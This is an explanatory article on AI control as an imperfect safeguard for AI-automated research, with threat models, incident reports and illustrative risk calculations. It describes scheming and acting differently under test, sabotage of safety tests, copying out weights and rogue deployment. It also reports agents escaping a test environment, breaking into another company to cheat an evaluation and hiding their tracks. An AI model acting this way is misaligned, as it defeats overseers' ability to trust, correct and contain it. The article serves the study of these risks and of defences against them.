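# AI Control as an Imperfect Safeguard for Automated AI Research

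## What is AI control, and how does it differ from alignment?

AI control is an approach to AI safety in which a developer sets up the work of its AI systems so that they cannot cause unacceptable harm, even if they have bad aims and work against the safeguards. Most other AI safety research is about alignment, which means giving an AI good aims. Control is meant to work even if alignment has failed and nobody has noticed. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, developed the approach in its present form around 2023. They propose it as a partial and temporary measure for when AI systems can already do serious research, including research on AI itself, but nobody yet knows how to make sure they deserve trust.

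### Agents, alignment and scheming

An AI agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot that only answers questions does most of its harm through the people who act on its answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan to reach goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It might create files, take actions on the web, or hand part of the job to another agent.

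Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. An AI can become misaligned without anyone intending it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. A developer may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Or the AI may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

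The coin agent hid nothing, and anyone watching could see it go wrong. Control researchers worry most about scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares this to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and is very good at covering it up. From the outside, the trader looks as lawful as an honest colleague, and more successful. Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation that worked with OpenAI on the study, says an AI needs three things to scheme: goals other than the ones its developer intended, a tendency to pursue them consistently across many situations, and enough knowledge of its own circumstances (for example, that it is being tested) to act on those goals.

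That kind of knowledge makes a good deal of evidence unreliable. OpenAI trained o3, a 2025 model, to read and reason about a written rule against covert action. In tests, the rate at which o3 deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information then fell from 13% to 0.4%. This may well be a real improvement, but the training also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and OpenAI found that such recognition lowers the rate by itself. A low score could therefore mean that the model has stopped scheming, or that it has learned to behave well when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI said at the time that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly start seriously harmful scheming, but it would be hard to get such evidence from behavioural tests alone, even if the danger were real.

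### The definition, clause by clause

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, opens *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) with Shlegeris and Greenblatt's definition of AI control. They argue that developers of powerful AI models should use safety measures that "prevent unacceptably bad outcomes", and that these measures must work "even if the AIs are misaligned and intentionally try to subvert" them.

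AI control places demands on developers and their safety measures, so strictly speaking, no model is controlled or uncontrolled on its own. The same model could be under control on an isolated computer where people check everything it sends out, and out of control a week later because an engineer gave it internet access and a password.

The definition doesn't list which outcomes count as "unacceptably bad." In a reply to Wentworth in the comments under the essay, Shlegeris gave the examples of an AI that escapes and an AI that sabotages research on a massive scale. Bengio and colleagues describe the worst case in general terms, as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A buggy script or a wasted night of computing is not nearly bad enough to count, so a controlled AI could still cause either one, even on purpose. Whoever applies the standard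 has to decide where the threshold lies, so two developers could both call their systems controlled and mean quite different things. The threshold is especially hard to set for research sabotage, because many small acts could each look tolerable and still add up to something that is not.

The words "even if" introduce an assumption, not a prediction, so Shlegeris and Greenblatt do not need to show that any existing model is scheming. Similarly, a bank that requires two people to open the vault is not accusing either of them of theft. The developer must assume the worst about the AI's aims, and so cannot count its good intentions as part of the case for safety. But the developer cannot also assume the worst about its abilities, because no safeguard would stop an AI that could do anything. The developer therefore has to estimate how capable the model is, and the safeguards are only as trustworthy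 as that estimate.

AI control has to protect against intentional subversion, which is much harder than protecting against accidents. A filter that catches 99 out of every 100 careless mistakes might catch none of the mistakes that a clever opponent designs to get past it.

Control concerns what an AI can do in a given setting, regardless of its goals. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for losing control of an AI: it has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. Alignment research works on the propensity, while control research assumes a bad propensity and works mainly on the opportunity, which includes how critical the systems the AI touches are, which channels it has to the outside world, and what permissions it has. For instance, an agent with access to cloud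 computing could set up new computing resources or copy out a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model elsewhere), while a customer service chatbot lacks these opportunities.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt add that developers can meet this standard without a fundamental research breakthrough. They limit that claim to "early transformatively useful AIs", roughly the first systems that could greatly speed up research, because stronger systems would be harder to control.

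### Motives and options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts the two approaches in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, using "motivation control" for shaping what an AI wants and "option control" for shaping what it is able to choose.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that compares its best "rogue" option, a way of gaining power that nobody intended, with its best option that stays within bounds. His human example is an employee deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking into the payment system. Her decision depends partly on how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to stealing, how much she dreads getting caught, and how content she is with her job. It also depends on her situation, since the payment system may be hard to break into, hold very little money, or alert someone within a minute. An employer can try to influence either her motives or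 her situation, and it is sensible to do both.

Carlsmith observes that society does the same with crime, making crimes difficult to commit and also teaching children that crime is wrong. He complains that writing about AI risk has focused too much on two extremes: an AI that people could trust with any option and any amount of power, and restrictions that would keep people safe however bad the AI's motives were. AI control, as Shlegeris and Greenblatt define it, belongs at the second extreme. In practice, a developer would apply it to models that it had also tried hard to align, so the arrangement would look more like the employer's.

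In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith explains that an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment. A developer can therefore try to keep a dangerous skill out of a model, or can harden the model's surroundings. Some defences in the environment monitor and respond, like prison guards, and others are static, like prison bars. Carlsmith also counts making good behaviour more attractive as option control, for example by offering an AI something it values in return for cooperation. This fits less neatly under AI control in the strict sense, because an offer works only on an AI whose motives respond to it.

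What the alignment side would have to achieve is clearest in the four steps that Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, sets out:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions in situations where it has no real chance of going rogue successfully.
2. Make sure that it is not faking its good behaviour there.
3. Study how AIs carry their habits from one kind of situation to another, until there is good reason to expect that this one will still follow instructions when it does have a chance.
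4. Make sure that the instructions rule out going rogue.

Carlsmith thinks the fourth step may be fairly straightforward but that each of the others involves deep challenges. The underlying problem is that nobody can safely run the decisive test, which would be to give an AI a real opportunity to seize power and see what it does. Control can be understood as a way of staying at the first step. As long as the safeguards hold, the AI never has a real chance to seize power, and the developer can put off the leap to the third step.

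### Four cases

Alignment and control are separate properties, and an AI can have either one without the other. For example, an agent that runs training experiments overnight at an AI company could be misaligned but still controlled.

Suppose first that the agent is aligned and the company has it under control. The agent does its work, the safeguards catch at most some honest errors, and the company has spent time and money on reviews it turned out not to need. If the agent is aligned and the company has no control over it, the same work gets done faster and for less money. Nothing terrible happens, but only because the agent has good aims, which the company may have no reliable way to confirm.

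AI control is designed for the case where an agent is misaligned. Such an agent might try to copy itself to an outside server, and the safeguards would stop it. It might calculate that any attempt would fail and simply do the experiments. It might also do them badly on purpose, in which case the company gets poor research but no catastrophe. Without the safeguards, the outcome depends on the agent's own calculations. It may show no sign of misalignment for months because no opportunity has yet been good enough to take, and nothing would stop it when one comes.

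The company may be unable to tell from the morning's logs whether an agent is aligned or is scheming and waiting. It has a better chance of finding out whether its safeguards work, since it can attack them itself. Real systems are messier than these four cases. An agent may behave well in nearly everything but have one bad habit, and safeguards may protect the model's weights closely but its research only loosely.

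### Misuse and security

AI control and protection against misuse can look similar, but they guard against different opponents. In misuse, the opponent is a person, such as someone who words a request for weapon-building instructions to get past a chatbot's refusals, a tactic known as jailbreaking. Developers defend against this partly by relying on the model to refuse. Control treats the model itself as a possible adversary, so the case for safety cannot depend on the model's willingness to refuse.

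Ordinary software security mostly keeps outsiders out, such as a thief who breaks into a company's servers to steal a model's weights. An AI agent is already inside, with a legitimate login and work that someone assigned it, so a misbehaving agent is most like a dishonest employee.

Some measures guard against both AIs and people. Carlsmith's standard example of changing an AI's immediate environment is improving an AI company's internal security so that a model has more trouble copying itself out, which would also make the model harder for a person to steal. The two threats can also combine. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person might direct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AIs should be free of it. Safeguards that work regardless of the AI's aims should help in that case too, provided the person cannot switch them off.

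### An older and wider meaning

The term "AI control" is older than the approach it now describes. Paul Christiano used it more broadly in *A possible stance for AI control research*, an early post on the website Arbital, at a time when he could still say the problem was unlikely to matter soon. Christiano thought AI control research was distinctive because it focused on methods that scale, meaning they keep working as well or better as AI improves. He said an approach might not scale if it relies on users to understand an agent's behaviour and judge it reliably afterwards. Much of today's control research would do badly by this test, because its advocates openly design safeguards for a limited range of AI ability.

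The narrower idea has a precursor in "boxing", the proposal to keep a dangerous AI shut away from the world. Carlsmith recalls that writers on alignment traditionally distrusted boxing because they thought the strategies of a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at every mental task, would be too varied and sophisticated for any box. The work that Carlsmith cites from Redwood Research, which begins in 2023, considered weaker AIs of roughly human level, and aimed to have them do valuable work under the restrictions as well as to confine them.

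Both senses are still in use, which causes some confusion. Casper and Mindermann follow engineers in using "control" to mean monitoring any system after its creation and intervening where necessary, which doesn't imply that the system might be working against anyone. A thermostat exercises control in this sense. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including the ability to halt it. They separately describe "AI control" as a nascent field. Casper and Mindermann warn that different authors define such terms inconsistently, so it helps to check which sense of "control" a policy document uses.

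### What control does not promise

Shlegeris told readers of Wentworth's essay that control "isn't a complete game plan", but described it as a tractable line of research that would make the situation safer. He accepted the essay as a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but it did not convince him that control should get less than about 20% of all safety research effort. Wentworth believes that most of the danger comes from later, stronger systems. Researchers still have to work out how to align AIs that no safeguard can contain. Carlsmith expects that developers will probably also need a mature science of motivation control by the time they build full superintelligence.

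No one offers control as a proof of safety. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that meeting their standard would "substantially reduce" the risks from intentional subversion, not eliminate them. Even that reduction depends on whether people have anticipated how an AI could get around their safeguards. Carlsmith's central worry about restricting an AI's options is that an advanced AI might find strategies that no human would have thought of, or that no human would recognise as dangerous while they were under way. Using only AIs of roughly human ability makes this much less likely but does not rule it out, because such an AI would probably have uneven skills and could be far better than its overseers at exactly the thing they had failed to guard against.

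## How much AI research do AI systems already do, and what could go wrong?

Automated AI research is AI research and development done by AI systems, with people supervising to varying degrees. By late 2026, the leading AI companies had handed over most of their coding and a good part of their experimental work to AI systems. People still picked most of the research questions and decided which results to believe.

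### Who does what

*When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work of building a large model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

Companies have delegated coding more than any other task. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic admits that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. Engineers also hand over problems they have barely described. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, one engineer gave Claude a little text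 and access to the computing cluster. Claude found the setting that caused the crashes in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days.

Agents are also very good at running experiments once someone has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI, and the model has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster.

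It is less clear how well agents choose questions and interpret results. In one Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued a wrong approach and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the first Claude's suggestion 64% of the time. This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement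 than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

People have delegated the big decisions about training to AI least of all. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers describe "signs of life". Agents do take part in training, though. OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that OpenAI's 81-page safety document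 for the models doesn't mention this help.

### What the companies' figures measure

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. Five months earlier the share was 1%. The headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, may overstate Claude's role. The figure measures how closely people supervised the work, not how much the work mattered, and the 26% could well be the easier part.

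Anthropic also compiled the number itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the AI-led share of research as one of three measures for the public to follow, along with how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the measures.

GovAI reports OpenAI's claim that, as of September 2026, its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days to finish. This describes the length of the tasks but not their share of OpenAI's research.

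Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His judgement about what caused the progress does not show how much of the research AI did.

Staff surveys of how much AI helps are also inconclusive. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in a similar staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer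 as a "no".

### An outside estimate

METR's November assessment avoids some of these problems because its researchers looked at whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. They spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

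METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that readers have to take a lot on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

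Doubling the pace of progress would take much more than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra (2026) gives the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power that goes into training and on the quality of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
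2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose that the two matter equally, so that the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour × experimental computing power. With the computing power unchanged, going two to three times as fast then takes 2² to 3² times the labour, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten times.

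Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the second step. If labour matters more than computing power, a smaller boost would be enough.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) adds some small-scale experimental evidence. In this pilot, researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Changing only the model therefore made participants about 1.8 times as fast, on a task where success is easy to measure.

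In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

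### Where agents still fall short

Most of the impressive results above come from tasks where the agent tries to raise a score. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without such a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments.

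The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had polled beforehand. But the research was poor, and their two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer repeatedly told them that their drafts were not good enough, and they added caveats when they should have rethought the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

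Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) offers similar evidence from another small case, a search system for telecom support tickets. The agents tended to make small local improvements and neglect larger design changes, and they often needed human "babysitting". Both studies predate December's strongest models.

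How much this weakness matters depends on what kind of work drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that brilliant ideas are rare and that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much work at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, agents with mediocre research taste could still greatly speed up AI development.

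### An unusual workplace

A coding agent at an insurance company might break the claims website, but one at an AI company may work close to things that hardly any other employer has: the weights of the most advanced models, the clusters that run them, the tests used to decide whether a model is safe, and the training of the next model.

The work often requires access to these. Claude could not have fixed the crashing training jobs without getting into the cluster, and a model that helps train another influences how the new model turns out. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed code changes before they are merged, so AI now checks code written mostly by AI. A flaw in training, unlike one in the insurance website, can pass into the next model, which may then do the research and review the code for the model after that.

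AI agents also produce more work than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even outside the technical teams, employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead.

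### Four kinds of harm

The most ordinary harm comes from honest mistakes. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent had to find a way to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model can handle. It tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the agent's paper, called this "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything. At an AI company, the same mistake could lead people to drop a safety method that works.

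Careless overreach is when an agent oversteps limits while pursuing the task it was given. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation.

In deliberate sabotage, the model intends the damage. Suppose a company asks a model to write safety tests for its successor, and the model quietly leaves out the cases that the successor would fail. The tests run without errors and the successor passes. Anyone who later notices the gap could easily take it for an honest mistake, because well-meaning people often write incomplete tests too.

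Loss of custody means the company no longer decides where a model runs or whether it stops. An agent might copy its weights to an outside server, or start an unrecorded copy of itself on the company's own cluster. METR calls this sort of danger "rogue deployment". Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the danger in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) judged that models at the time would find it very hard to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents.

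AI control is designed to prevent deliberate sabotage and deliberate attempts to escape custody. It also helps against overreach, because a barrier that stops a determined agent from copying the weights will stop a careless one too. It helps least with honest errors. A reviewer looking for tampering may find nothing suspicious in a sincere but bad argument, and such arguments are easy to miss because research is hard to judge.

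It can be hard to tell which kind of harm has occurred. Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks, which one would not expect from mere carelessness. A company that relies on control can intervene without first determining an agent's motive.

### Weaker safeguards on the inside

At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, Manning and Alan Chan, also of GovAI, warned that safeguards are often not strictest where the models are newest and have the most access. Gioino (2026) reported their remarks on 2 October in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He also doubted that the safety tests companies publish before a release reflect how the companies have been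 using the model.

The companies have admitted part of this. OpenAI said it intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the public versions' monitoring and automatic filters when they hacked three companies during tests.

These admissions concern tests, so they are weaker evidence about everyday research. A company that wants to know the worst a model can do has a good reason to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse. Chan called the missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not point to a specific case.

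The type of safeguard that is missing also matters. Many of the filters on a public chatbot exist to stop strangers from misusing it, and a company could reasonably drop some of them for its own staff. Control depends more on monitoring what agents do and limiting what they can access. OpenAI's case is more worrying in that respect, because Gioino notes that the company did have monitoring, but it failed to flag what the agents were doing.

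Some companies now treat this as a separate problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section on AI control among its safeguards. Chan and Manning's GovAI paper, whose co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that governments should go further. It proposes auditors inside the companies, a way to shut down high-stakes experiments if necessary, and a requirement that AI research and development take place in secure environments, such as networks with no outside connection.

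## Why can an imperfect safeguard be worth having?

No safeguard that an AI company puts around its agents will stop every harmful act. The pumps, valves and backup generators in a nuclear power station sometimes fail too, and engineers have long had to calculate how much protection imperfect parts provide. They call the risk that remains despite the safeguards residual risk. Three short calculations show when imperfect safeguards can make that risk small and when they cannot. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real AI safeguard.

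### Several leaky layers

Suppose an AI company has three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of harmful acts, and an act does damage only if it gets past all three. If the safeguards fail independently, meaning an act that gets past one is no more likely to get past the next, then the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Together, the three safeguards protect as well as a single one that misses one act in a thousand, which the company might not know how to build.

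Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) traces the idea through nuclear reactors, computer security, aviation and chemical plants. In aviation it is called the "Swiss cheese model", in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Bengio and colleagues give the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing. None of these fully prevents infection, but together they greatly reduce it.

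Bengio and colleagues apply defence in depth to AI broadly, including layers outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. They expect layering to help with accidents, malfunctions and misuse, but to help less with risks that spread through society, such as effects on jobs. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) had already cautioned that defence in depth was unlikely to be sufficient on its own. By November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025), developers were adopting it to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails.

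A plan without backups can fail because of a single false assumption. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, including that AI abilities will not jump suddenly and that Google can tell which abilities are dangerous. It argues that the whole plan fails if any one of them is false. If the eight conditions were independent and each 90% likely, there would be only a 43% chance that all of them hold. The essay credits Google with one real backup, since it plans to use AI control if alignment fails.

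### When the layers fail together

The 0.1% figure depends on the safeguards failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a single cause that all three share.

1. Each safeguard misses 10% of harmful acts, and a tenth of that is 1%. These acts get past all three safeguards together.
2. The remaining misses, 9% for each safeguard, are still independent. The share of acts that gets past all three in this way is 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07%.
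3. In total, about 1.07% of harmful acts get through, more than ten times as many as before.

For n safeguards that each miss a share p of harmful acts, where β (beta) is the fraction of those misses that comes from the common cause, the share that gets through is

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Engineers call this the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say it is the de facto choice for such calculations because IEC 61508, an international safety standard, includes it.

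The number of safeguards, n, appears only in the second term, so adding more doesn't reduce the first. A fourth safeguard would lower the total from 1.07% to only 1.01%, whereas halving β would lower it to 0.59% with the original three. A company in this position should therefore spend its money on making its safeguards less alike.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) offers the same fraction, 0.1, as a "presumably conservative" value of β for deciding which parts of a nuclear plant need closer study. It also reports that most of the recent plant studies had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage. But the IAEA's figure is for equipment such as pumps and valves, and AI safeguards could easily share more of their faults. The IAEA warns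 analysts about components that seem different but contain identical parts. Two monitoring programs with different instructions would fit that description if both ran on the same AI model.

People can also overlook a shared cause because only one component has failed so far. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) describes an emergency diesel generator that failed to start in its monthly test because paint had jammed part of its fuel system. Workers had painted the generator just after the previous test. Nobody had recently painted the other generator, so the failure looked isolated.

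The NRC did not accept that. The underlying fault was the staff's failure to check that the generator still worked after maintenance, and the same staff maintained the other generator under the same procedures. If the schedule had been different, they might have painted both generators. For the same reason, the NRC does not treat a successful test of the second generator as proof that the two share no weakness. An AI company that finds one of its monitors switched off by mistake should likewise consider what else the same carelessness could have switched off.

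Dung and Mai (2025) apply this reasoning to alignment in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only once in ten billion times if they were independent. If their failures coincided perfectly, they would all fail 10% of the time, and a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be better. By the formula above, the ten techniques lose nearly all their advantage over that single technique if just a tenth of their failures have a common cause.

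Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models: having people rate a model's answers, having another AI rate them, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. The same five conditions could make all three fail. One is that a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour. These are theoretical judgements, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory.

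They left monitoring and similar measures out of the comparison, but consider them promising additions because these measures work so differently from the methods compared. This is a good argument for adding control to alignment. But the two layers can still share a fault. If a company uses one AI to watch another and has trained both with the same flawed method, the fault that made the worker untrustworthy may also affect the monitor.

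### Many small acts or one large one

In the second calculation, a misaligned agent tries to corrupt ten experiments, one after another. A check detects each attempt half the time, and the company stops the agent after the first detection. The agent's chance of corrupting all ten undetected is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. On average, it corrupts about one experiment before the company stops it.

If the agent needs only one act, such as sending the model's weights to an outside server, the same check fails half the time. Nobody can undo the leak afterwards, so it doesn't help that the check would probably have noticed a second attempt.

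Even a poor check is useful against a long enough series of harmful acts. If each act has an independent 10% chance of being caught, ten in a row would go undetected about 35% of the time, but fifty in a row only about 0.5% of the time. If the check cannot detect a certain trick at all, however, the agent can use it fifty times at no more risk than using it once. The company also has to act on what the check finds, because logging an alert and letting the agent keep working gives hardly any protection.

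Partial safeguards therefore suit harms that build up over many acts and that people can undo. Much research sabotage is like this, since a company that catches an agent late can still throw out its results and repeat the experiments. But leaving just one case out of an important safety test might be enough to cause harm, and the company might act on the test's result long before anyone finds the gap.

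Making a single irreversible act impossible, or requiring a person's approval first, is much safer than hoping someone notices it. A company can sometimes also split such an act into many smaller ones. For example, if it limits how much data can leave its network each hour, copying out a very large file might take days, giving people many chances to spot the transfer.

### The cost of false alarms

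The discussion so far has left out false alarms, which real safeguards raise when they flag harmless acts. Because nearly everything an agent does is harmless, even a tiny false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose that agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A check that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be true. If each alert took ten minutes to review, one person would need about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks, to review them all.

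That might be worthwhile if each of the 10 actions could cause a disaster. But people have to review the alerts, and Anthropic's employees already lack the time to read everything their agents write. Bengio and colleagues point out that human oversight is limited by automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily, and by how fast people can make decisions. A reviewer who has dismissed the last hundred alerts will probably be quick to dismiss the next. If tired reviewers dismiss a third of the true alerts, the check stops six harmful actions instead of nine.

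Adding checks can mean more false alerts and more time spent reviewing them. With three such checks, any of which can raise an alert, there would be about 3,000 false alerts and 500 hours of review. The company could instead use a second check only to sort the alerts from the first. If the second check confirmed 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, people would need three hours to review the remaining 18 or so alerts. But the two checks together would miss about two of the ten harmful actions, compared with one for the first check alone. Unless it finds a better check, a company has to trade off misses against false alerts.

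Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for the money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. They say a safety technique can fail because developers are unwilling to accept that loss. A check that interrupts engineers a thousand times for every nine real problems has a high safety tax, and someone under deadline may well turn it off. A slightly less sensitive check that people keep using could protect the company better.

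### Accepting imperfect alignment

AI control puts imperfect safeguards around a model, while Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes accepting imperfection in alignment itself. The essay is its author's opinion, but its ideas have motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research.

The name comes from bowling. A child's first throw will almost certainly end up in the gutter, unless bumpers along the sides keep the ball in the lane. In the same way, the author expects developers to misjudge how to align a model and wants them to be able to notice and correct the error. They would do this in a loop:

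1. Train the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, using the methods available.
2. Audit it at several points during training with many different methods, some of which examine its behaviour and some its internal workings.
3. If there is a warning sign, look for the likely cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again.
4. Once the model passes, start using it, but keep monitoring it and return to the third step if a serious warning sign appears.

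Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that they gamed coding tasks to earn rewards, and changed the training, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The author doesn't think any single audit method would be reliable enough, but thinks half a dozen largely independent ones, each built with real effort, should catch any dangerous misalignment in an AI of roughly human expert ability. This is defence in depth again, with the same weakness that the audits could all miss the same problem.

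Trial and error adds a problem, because each new attempt gives a misaligned model another chance to pass the audits. Suppose that aligned models always pass and misaligned ones pass 1% of the time. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, then about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, then about half of the models that pass are misaligned, even though the audits are just as good. People who agree about the quality of the audits can therefore find this plan reassuring or alarming, depending on how hard they think alignment is.

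Anthropic's author acknowledges this dependence on prior beliefs, and thinks a full set of excellent bumpers might survive thousands of rounds, while two or three could fail after a handful.

Unlike control, the bumpers plan collects evidence about how well aligned the model is, which lets developers be more selective about safeguards. That would save money and reduce false alarms. It would also make the layers of protection depend on each other, since a model that fooled the audits might then get looser restrictions.

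### Comparing the risk with the alternatives

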